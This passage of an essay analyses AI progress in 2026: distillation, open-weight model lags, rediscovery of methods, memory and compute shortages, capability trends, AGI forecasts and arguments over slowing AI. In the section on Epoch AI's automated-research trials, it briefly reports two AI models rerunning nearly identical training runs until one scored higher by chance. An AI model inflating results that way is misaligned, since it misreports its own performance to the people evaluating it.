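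They disagree more about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None gave a figure, and each side has a reason to prefer its own answer.

In its essay, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but doubts that it can make up for having a tenth as much. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, to teach smaller models to reason like its R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.8 percent for R1, while one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent. The "billions of tokens"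 in the agencies' accusation would therefore be enough to make a real difference if the model being trained was large enough. But models usually also need a lot of training by trial and error, which a company has to do for itself.

Distillation gives the copier a model's abilities, though, but not the method that produced them. A student trained on o1's answers may solve the same problems, but its developers haven't learned how OpenAI trained o1 or what it tried first. They can sell a similar product without being closer to inventing the next one. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Distillation can therefore bring followers closer to the frontier while doing little to replace the exchange of ideas that might have moved the frontier faster.

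Unauthorized distillation may also become harder. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now coordinate against it, and Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of models built this way might not hold up as detection improves. A company can also offer its best model only to selected customers.

### How far behind open-weight models are

If ideas spread quickly, companies that release open-weight models should stay close to the leaders, and they do. In the most recent estimate of general ability, from May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used an index that combines scores from many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several more recent estimates for particular skills, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports another from the UK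 AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

| Published | What the researchers tested | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cyber skills (UK AI Security Institute) | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
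| October 2026 | Cyber skills (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |

The later rows measure different things, so their longer lags don't mean that open-weight models are falling behind. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on important benchmarks, according to DW. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, but that Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 can handle many of the coding tasks that pushed Anthropic's annualized revenue past $65 billion.

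Open-weight models may still be further behind than the short lags indicate. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests that anyone can download and eight to ten on tests whose questions are private. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. The lags also measure the time between public releases, so they understate the lead of a company that keeps a model to itself for three months before releasing it.

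Even if the four-month lag is accurate, it wouldn't show that secret methods had leaked. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released a little under six months earlier, scored 150. Those scores are too close to separate the two models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5, although it labels that estimate speculative. If methods improve threefold a year, as in the earlier example, general progress over those months accounts for a factor of about 1.7. The rest of Moonshot's efficiency advantage, a factor of more than six, has some other cause.

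Moonshot might have learned OpenAI's methods from someone who had worked there. It might equally have distilled American models, used other Chinese companies' papers, invented better methods of its own, or trained its model to do well on the kind of test the index includes. The scores would look the same in every case. It would be better evidence of a leak if a company's model used a distinctive method that a competitor had never published, but outsiders can hardly look for that when both companies keep their methods secret.

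### Making the same discovery twice

Companies don't need leaks if they can find the same things independently. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that many results in theoretical computer science had assumed. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for a set of true-or-false variables satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables, whatever the method.

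OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, according to The New York Times' *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it came with a machine-checked proof and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core of its algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release, with no human input. Neither company had to wait for the other, so secrecy would have delayed this result by days at most.

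It was an unusually favorable case. The problem was famous, all the earlier work on it was public, and anyone who found a proof could check it with few resources. Both companies' models had presumably become good enough to solve it at about the same time. Someone looking for a better way to train a model has no list of famous problems to start from, and may need thousands of chips to find out whether an idea works.

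Researchers can also rediscover a method quickly from only a hint. DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2 in late 2020 but didn't publish the details until July 2021. By then a small academic team, knowing only the general outline, had built a program called RoseTTAFold. Its average accuracy score was about 80 percent, against 90 for AlphaFold 2, according to Epoch AI's essay. After OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, several competitors built reasoning models within months. Epoch AI also repeats a rumor that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. Some of those companies may already have been working on the idea.

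Yet MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.AI) use much more compute on experiments than on the final training of their models, according to the same essay. Companies that follow would have little reason to experiment if copying were easy. These two are evidently not getting the answers from elsewhere, or not in enough detail to use them.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of rediscovery, though with AI models instead of human researchers. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Human researchers had recently done so with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

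By a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar running times, the figure was 15 percent, and even that gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol already knew. Epoch AI put the figure for Fable 5 at 2 percent and concluded that its method did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Epoch AI had to remove those gains.

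The AI company Prime Intellect got a similar result when it had models look for ways to speed up training, also without internet access. None found a fundamentally new method, and the techniques in the best solutions resembled ones already in the literature.

These results are only a weak reason to doubt that a withheld method will soon turn up elsewhere. SDPO is a single method, and a good human team would have months to work on the problem and far more than 3,000 hours of processor time. The team might also have a competitor's product to study, as followers did with o1.

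Epoch AI's later trials give more support to the laboratory staff's argument. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any model, but fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 didn't match the human result even when given the paper's text. If the same is true of people, a written description leaves out much of what is needed to make a method work, and a competitor might gain more by hiring one of the inventors than by reading their paper.

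### Who is left out

Companies can also get ideas by hiring researchers from other companies, if they can afford them. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most small companies can't compete with OpenAI and Anthropic on pay. The exceptions tend to be startups founded by famous researchers. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence and raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, so the company began with both his knowledge and the money to use it. Small companies without such a founder have to rely on open-weight models and what other companies publish.

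Universities lose more knowledge to AI companies than they gain from them. When a professor joins Anthropic, the company gains what the professor knows, but the students who would have learned it no longer do. Few researchers move from companies to universities, and those who do generally can't publish their former employer's methods. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* argues that companies are misguided if they hope to speed up science by spending lavishly on a few stars, because good institutions make many people more productive and last longer than any one career.

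Academics also get less help from the companies' publications than they used to. A 2026 Stanford report noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training software, the amount of compute or the size of the datasets behind their models, according to The Information. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, told The Information that open research "needs to survive", partly to defend democracy, and he wants to encourage academics to do more of it. But academics lack the chips for large experiments, so they can hardly make up for what the companies withhold.

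Outside safety researchers have a further difficulty, because they have to show how they know something. Suppose a model misleads its users, and an outside researcher suspects that the company rewarded it during training for sounding confident. A competitor that hires someone from the company can ask them about it and change its own training the same week, without explaining why. The outside researcher might hear about it privately from a friend who works there, but can't cite the conversation without getting the friend into trouble, and probably can't afford to repeat the training to check.

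## Whether AI progress has slowed

If scarce memory and secrecy were holding AI back badly, growth in computing power or in models' abilities might have slowed by late 2026. Growth in computing power did slow, but in 2024, about two years before Hassabis spoke of a memory shortage. The best models have improved at least as fast since January 2026 as in the two years before.

### Computing power

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. This total grew roughly sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year.

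The drop from six to 2.5 is a poor measure of the memory shortage's effect, because 2023 was an exceptional year and growth began to slow well before the shortage. If scarce memory reduced chip production in 2026, growth should have slowed again. Epoch AI found some sign of this, but the change wasn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. But Google's chips were selling faster than ever. Broadcom, which produces them, shipped about 65 percent more in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, and the computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips are more powerful, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

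Capacity to run agents has grown much faster. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that it grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the same chips' capacity for 8-bit calculation grew 2.6-fold. Li counted all chips sold to date rather than one quarter's sales, but that explains little of the gap, since 2.6 is close to 2.5. Most of the gap comes from how Li rates a chip. Computing power is the number of calculations a chip can do in a second, while Li's index of inference performance, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), also accounts for memory and how fast chips exchange data.

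Suppose a new chip calculates 1.5 times as fast as an old one and has three times the memory bandwidth. When an agent has a long record, the old chip spends most of its time waiting for data, so the new chip may produce nearly three times as much text. By Li's figures, each unit of computing power could support about 77 percent more agent work than a year earlier.

Neither figure isolates the effect of memory. If Nvidia can't finish a chip for lack of HBM, both counts omit the chip, which would have added both calculating power and memory. Both figures would have been higher without the shortage, but we can't work out from them by how much. Memory could have been scarce even with the 4.6 figure, because designers could have put the limited HBM into fewer, better-equipped chips.

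Computing capacity, like memory supply, can grow fast and still fall short of demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text Nvidia's latest chips could produce if they all ran a model like Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Those chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They could produce an estimated 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000, as an agent's might. Epoch AI put demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The top of that range is a fifth of the supply for short requests and eight times the supply for long ones.

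Epoch AI also estimated that demand was growing about 10-fold a year and supply 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand would overtake supply even for short requests in about 18 months. The demand figures are very uncertain because they rest partly on reports of how many tokens engineers at Apple and Meta use, and nobody outside the companies knows the size of the models that process those tokens.

In the same estimates, the total memory bandwidth of AI chips was growing 4.1-fold a year, faster than their computing power at 3.4-fold, so Epoch AI expects computing power to set the long-run growth of supply. These figures compare memory and computing power only in the chips that companies managed to build, so they don't rule out that a memory shortage limited how many chips could be built.

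The frontier labs have also grown faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while new compute installed worldwide grew 2.7-fold in 2025. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Spending is an imperfect guide to computing power when memory is pushing up chip prices, but the pattern is what we would expect if the richest companies were outbidding everyone else.

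### What models can do

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. It uses a method that Ho and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's result on a benchmark follows

result = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply results rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the questions right. The computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known results at once. Two models that never took the same test can therefore still be compared, through other models that took both tests.

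The best score rose by about 8.2 points a year until early 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a secondary source. Those figures fit Epoch AI's own statement that growth sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. The table shows some of the leading models since then, as well as GPT-4, whose score comes from Globaia's website.

| Released | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
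| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 122 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 154 |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 169 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 174 |

From Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5.2, the record rose by 20 points in just under a year, well above the earlier trend of 15.5. But this depends heavily on one model. The day before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the record was 169, only 15 points above Gemini 3 Pro's score and almost exactly on the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also warn that Fable's score is a single data point. Gemini's score is uncertain too, with a range of about 152 to 158. So there is good evidence that progress on the index did not slow after January 2026, but only weak evidence that it sped up.

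Epoch AI changed its statistical method shortly before Fable's release, but this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. A more basic problem is that a point has no fixed meaning outside the index, so going from 164 to 174 may be harder, or matter more to users, than going from 144 to 154.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Epoch AI later found that this growth sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Globaia now gives a doubling time of 129 days for the length of work AI can do on its own, which would turn a one-hour limit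 into a seven-hour limit within a year. But a single doubling time can't show whether the pace changed in January 2026, and Globaia is a weak source for the figure.

Both measures favor work that a computer can grade. Companies train their models heavily on such work, so an ability that is hard to grade, such as judging which research question is worth asking, could improve more slowly without affecting either measure.

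Capability sped up in the same year that hardware growth slowed. Delay may explain part of this, since a company that bought chips in 2023 would have used many of them to train models released in 2024 or later. But by November 2026 hardware had been growing more slowly for nearly three years, and the index was still on or above its trend. The frontier labs probably made up the difference both by using better methods and by getting a larger share of the chips.

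The cost of reaching a given score has also kept falling. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that it drops about 13-fold a year, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that no other transformative technology had become cheaper so quickly. The rate varies greatly by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.2-fold on the harder AIME 2024. Epoch AI has found annual falls ranging from ninefold to 900-fold for different levels of performance.

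More expensive memory would offset only part of the fall in the cost of running a model. HBM made up about 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips at the end of 2025. If its price rose by 121 percent, as TrendForce forecasts for 2027, and nothing else changed, the components would cost 76 percent more. Even if the whole cost of running a model rose by that much, a 13-fold fall would still be a sevenfold one. But cheaper models do not make the best model any better, so these figures are better evidence of who can afford AI than of how fast the frontier is moving.

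### Better methods

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main cause of recent growth in what models can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. If the best models of 2026 needed less compute than one from the year before, their developers must have found much better ways to use it.

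Kaplan was arguing about how to measure AI in order to pace its development, and the case for measuring capability directly is stronger if compute is a poor guide to capability. But Kaplan also knows how much compute Anthropic used, while outsiders have to guess, and wrote that their guesses had typically been too high. Any estimate of algorithmic progress that relies on those guesses will be too low for recent models.

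Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. We can combine this with the hardware figures to see how much a slowdown in chips matters. Effective compute, which counts both the chips and the efficiency of the methods, grows as follows:

- With hardware growing sixfold a year, as in 2023, effective compute grows 6 × 6 = 36-fold.
- With hardware growing 2.5-fold, effective compute grows 2.5 × 6 = 15-fold.

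Growth of 36-fold a year means a doubling every 2.3 months, and 15-fold growth means one every 3.1 months (12 × ln 2 / ln(annual growth)). Cutting hardware growth by more than half therefore lengthens the doubling time by only a third, so the industry would need about 16 months to make the progress it would otherwise have made in 12. At the slower rate, better methods account for about two thirds of the doublings, which fits Kaplan's claim that they dominate.

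The memory shortage could explain only part of those four months. Going by the forecasts for 2027, unlimited memory would let the industry make about 30 percent more AI processors before electricity became the limit. When effective compute grows 15-fold a year, 30 percent more hardware puts the industry only about five weeks ahead. If the shortage takes away the same fraction of hardware every year, the delay stays at about five weeks, and it grows only if that fraction grows.

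This calculation assumes that the labs' own computing power grows as fast as worldwide chip sales, which was too pessimistic for OpenAI. If hardware grows fourfold a year, the doubling time is 2.6 months. The calculation also assumes that labs keep using the same share of their chips to build models, which is too optimistic if customers take a growing share, and that better methods help as much on a small computer as on a large one. The most important assumption is that methods keep improving sixfold a year however many chips researchers have. Hassabis's argument that "the cloud is our workbench" is a reason to doubt that.

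### Whether better methods need more chips

At the opposite extreme, progress in methods might depend entirely on hardware. If each doubling of hardware lets researchers double the efficiency of their methods, efficiency grows sixfold when hardware grows sixfold, but only 2.5-fold when hardware grows 2.5-fold. Effective compute would then grow 6.25-fold a year and double every 4.5 months instead of 3.1. The five-week delay from scarce memory would become about three and a half months, because less hardware would also mean less efficient methods.

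The truth presumably lies between these extremes, and economists have tried to find out where. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see whether a lab can make up for missing compute by employing more researchers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is well above one, a lab can replace most of the missing compute with people and still make similar progress. If it is close to zero, a lab needs compute and researchers in roughly fixed proportions, so extra researchers have little to do without more chips.

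Whitfill and Wu got contradictory answers. When they used the total amount of research compute, it looked easy to replace with people. When they adjusted for how large the best models had become, compute and people each seemed to be of little use without the other. They made the adjustment because more compute doesn't necessarily allow more useful experiments. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a lab whose compute grows fourfold in a year can run 20 percent fewer full-size experiments than it could the year before.

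Hassabis's workbench argument supports the less reassuring result. But that result depends on frontier models getting bigger, because otherwise full-size experiments wouldn't need more compute. Kaplan's figures suggest that the training of Anthropic's models did not grow nearly that fast. The study also covers only four companies and ends in 2024, so it can't settle the question for 2026.

Since then, researchers have begun to hand much of their work to AI agents. According to Epoch AI, the value of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling roughly every month. Using agents makes it harder to replace compute with labor, because some of the labor now runs on the same kind of chips. A lab short of memory may have to choose between running an experiment and running the agents that would write the code for the next one. But if the agents help researchers pick better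 experiments, the lab may need to run fewer experiments.

Compute also affects how much a discovery improves efficiency. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important improvements from those years from small models to test their effect, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other improvements they found in the literature multiplied this by less than ten, so the total gain was less than 100-fold.

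They found much of the missing gain when they compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew as they increased compute. By extrapolating to the size of frontier models and adding estimates from other studies, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the change to the transformer.

Suppose a new design is three times as efficient as the old one in a small experiment, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A company using a million times as much compute as the experiment would get a 192-fold gain (3 × 2^6). A university that tests the same design on a small computer would find only the threefold gain and may reasonably conclude that the design isn't very important.

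If many discoveries work this way, slower growth in hardware also slows algorithmic progress as researchers usually measure it, even if they have just as many ideas. But Gundlach and colleagues found little such effect for many of the other improvements they tested. The result depends mostly on one exceptional invention, and the next few years may not bring another like it. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Methods can contribute most of the growth in capability even if researchers need chips to discover them.

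### Hassabis's changing forecasts

Hassabis brought his forecast of AGI forward several times in 2026. In Davos in January, he expected it in five to ten years, heise's *Google DeepMind CEO* reported. He said AI still lacked several things, including long-term planning and the ability to keep learning after training. He later shortened his forecast from "three to five years" to "two to three years", according to the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

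| When he spoke (2026) | His forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| January | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| April | Very likely within five years | By spring 2031 |
| June | Three to five years, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Between January and October, Hassabis brought the near end of his AGI forecast forward by more than two years and the far end by more than six. The passage of time alone would have taken nine months off the forecast. He told the Wall Street Journal in October that he kept bringing his expected date closer. The statements aren't fully comparable, since a very good chance of AGI within five years doesn't rule out a small chance of a much longer wait. But the direction is clear, and he used the same demanding definition of AGI both times.

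Hassabis's forecasts are good evidence of what he meant in January, though they could be wrong and the head of an AI business has reasons to sound optimistic. He shortened them during months when memory makers said they were falling further behind demand. If he ever believed that scarce memory would delay AGI by years, he must have seen other progress that more than made up for it. In April he gave the shorter forecast and called compute the biggest bottleneck in the same interview, so he evidently thinks AI can progress rapidly despite a serious shortage.

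### DeepMind's late model

Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model in early August. By then, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, Google's strongest released model was behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

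Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that they blamed the delays on Google not giving enough priority to coding. One of them traced many of the mistakes to the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on coding and agents. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve in those areas. Nobody Nolan quoted on the delays blamed a lack of chips, though a compute shortage would be an obvious explanation.

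The worldwide memory shortage can't easily explain why Google fell behind, since its competitors had to buy memory from the same three manufacturers. Google's own decisions about chips might explain some of it. Its researchers had complained that they couldn't get enough chips, and one engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to a failing project by reorganizing and reallocating "compute and priorities". A team given too few chips for coding experiments could describe its problem as a lack of priority. Google also released three smaller Flash models while the larger one was late. It may have done so because it was short of serving capacity, or because the larger model wasn't good enough at coding.

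The delays are therefore weak evidence for Hassabis's claim. They do show that a lab can lose months for reasons unrelated to memory supply, so it is risky to infer the effect of a shortage from model release dates.

### What would show that AI could have gone faster

Rapid progress can't refute Hassabis's claim that scarce memory slows AI, because we can't observe how fast AI would have improved without the shortage. Suppose the Epoch index rose by 20 points in the past year but would have risen by 23 with plentiful memory. Hassabis would be right, even though 20 points is faster than the earlier trend. Rapid progress does count against Albergotti's stronger suggestion that shortages and secrecy might act as natural guardrails, because the best models still improved at least as quickly as before.

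The labs could learn more about how the shortage affects progress from their own records. A lab could list every experiment its researchers proposed, note which ones it postponed for lack of chips, and later run a random selection of those. If the postponed experiments led to useful improvements nearly as often as the ones it ran at once, the shortage was slowing its progress a lot. If they almost never did, researchers were already choosing well and the shortage mainly removed poor ideas. The selection would have to be random because the lab would otherwise run the most promising of the postponed experiments and overestimate the shortage's effect.

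Outsiders could compare labs that secured their chips before the shortage with labs that did not, and check whether the capability gap between them widened in 2026. Differences in funding would complicate this comparison, since a lab with the money to order early can also pay for better researchers. Looking at changes within each lab would help, as would knowing how each lab divided its chips between customers and research.

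New memory factories will provide another test. If the shortage eases in 2028 and the labs give the extra chips to researchers, progress should speed up some months later, mostly at the labs that were shortest of chips. A speed-up across all labs would be weaker evidence that the shortage had slowed AI, because AI agents may be doing much more of the research by then. If electricity is the limit by 2028, extra memory may change very little, even if scarce memory slowed AI in 2026.

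Measuring the effect of secrecy would require a different kind of record. Several labs could tell a trusted outsider when they discovered each of their important methods, and the outsider could measure how long the others took to find it. Gaps of a few weeks would support the lab staff who think secrecy makes no difference, while gaps of a year or more would support the view that Albergotti attributed to Hassabis, especially if the labs that lacked a method had used many chips to look for it.

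## Whether a slower pace is a good thing

People disagree about whether any delay to AI from scarce memory and secrecy is bad, even one of only a few months. In January 2026 Hassabis suggested that society could use the time. Others object that people will die before AI can help cure them, and that rivals will use any delay to catch up. By the end of the year several leaders of AI companies, including Hassabis, were calling for ways to slow AI by agreement, so that someone could decide what to slow and when.

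### Extra time from any source

Hassabis discussed the pace of AI at Davos with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. dig.watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) dates the session to 20 January, the day before Semafor published its interview. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis thought a "slightly slower pace" than he and others were forecasting might help society handle AI well. His own forecast at the time was five to ten years until AGI.

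Some of his reasons were technical. He was sure researchers could make AI safe if they had enough time and the best of them worked together, but thought it would be much harder if rival projects were racing. He also worried about society. He was surprised that so few economists were studying what happens after AGI, and he didn't know whether today's institutions could share out the new wealth fairly. He wondered where people would find purpose if they no longer got it from their jobs.

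An extra year to study these questions is equally useful to an economist whether it comes from a treaty or a shortage of memory chips. That is the case for welcoming delay from any source, and for Albergotti's idea that shortages could act as guardrails. But a shortage provides only part of what Hassabis asked for. He told the Davos audience that a slower pace "would require some coordination", and a shortage doesn't make rival laboratories work together. It also gives them one more thing to compete for.

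Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own. He thought AI might be better than people at everything within one or two years, and wished it would take five to ten. The session's chair, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, pointed out that he could slow down. Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement to slow down on both sides would be very hard to enforce. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China. The competition would then be between him and Hassabis, he said, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

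Amodei was therefore already proposing to gain time through a chip shortage, but only in China. A worldwide memory shortage would be easier to enforce than a treaty because nobody would have to check for cheating, since governments can't secretly run chips that were never finished. But it doesn't give American companies the lead Amodei wanted them to have before they slowed down.

### The cost of waiting

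In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure existed. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people who would otherwise have lived will die in each year of delay.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to calculate how much risk is worth taking to avoid such a delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. Refusing the operation stands for delaying superintelligence, which is also dangerous because about 170,000 people already die every day.

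Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, and assumes they have 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would lead to medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At that age about 0.07 percent of people die each year, which implies an average of roughly 1,400 more years of life. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, then launching it today lengthens the average life when

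(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

This figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, but hardly anyone who wants a slower pace wants to wait forever.

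Bostrom's later models are more useful here because they allow the risk to fall while people wait. Suppose the risk of dying from the launch is 20 percent today, and people have a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying from other causes each year, which leaves them 40 years of life on average. Waiting a year is worthwhile if safety research lowers the launch risk to below about 18 percent in that time, because the better chance of surviving the launch makes up for the deaths during the wait. If research would lower it only to 19 percent, launching now is better.

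But 2.5 percent is too high for a short delay. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of the world's population. He gets the higher rate by assuming people are equally likely to die at any age, whereas most people die old. At the actual rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from 20 percent to about 19.4 percent, so the case for waiting a year or two is stronger than his model implies.

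If the memory shortage delays superintelligence by five weeks, the lower of the estimates in the previous section, about 6 million people will die in that time at the same death rate. In practice, superintelligence would not have saved most of them. Bostrom himself notes that treatments developed with weaker AI would need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world, and treatments developed with superintelligence would presumably face some of the same delays.

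Bostrom also argues that extra time is worth more at some stages than at others. Until AGI exists, safety researchers can study only its predecessors, so he expects them to make moderate progress. Once developers have a system that is ready to deploy, he expects very fast progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. On many of his assumptions, the best policy is to get to AGI quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before deploying it widely. If he is right, the memory shortage of 2026 is slowing AI at the wrong stage, before AGI exists.

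Amodei agrees that the timing matters but thinks the valuable period has already begun. When people called for a pause in 2023, he writes, the question was what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying them to prevent such behavior was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models and that another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

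They disagree partly because they are trying to protect different people. Bostrom leaves out future generations, though he acknowledges that counting them can justify very long delays, since extinction would prevent all their lives. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he posted online for discussion, he warned that the paper omits other important factors and doesn't show which timeline would be best overall.

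Interests differ even among people alive today. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. By this reasoning, Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician, should be more impatient than most people. But he calls the argument for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances, because he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He evidently thinks that the risk is high and that time would reduce it, and if both are true, waiting is better under Bostrom's formulas.

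The other main drawback of delay is losing ground to rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This objection applies less to a memory shortage than to a pause that only some countries observe, because a shortage affects buyers everywhere, though it affects poorer ones more.

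Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could backfire. Companies could move their work abroad or into secret military programs, governments could build an oppressive system to enforce the pause, and a pause that came too early could make people unwilling to try again. None of these applies to a shortage, because nobody has to order or enforce it. Two other items on his list do apply, since a delay keeps people exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could reduce, and progress may jump when the delay ends.

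### Slowing down on purpose

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026) proposed an American standards body for the most capable models. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that regulates stockbrokers under federal oversight. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and AI companies would provide most of the money.

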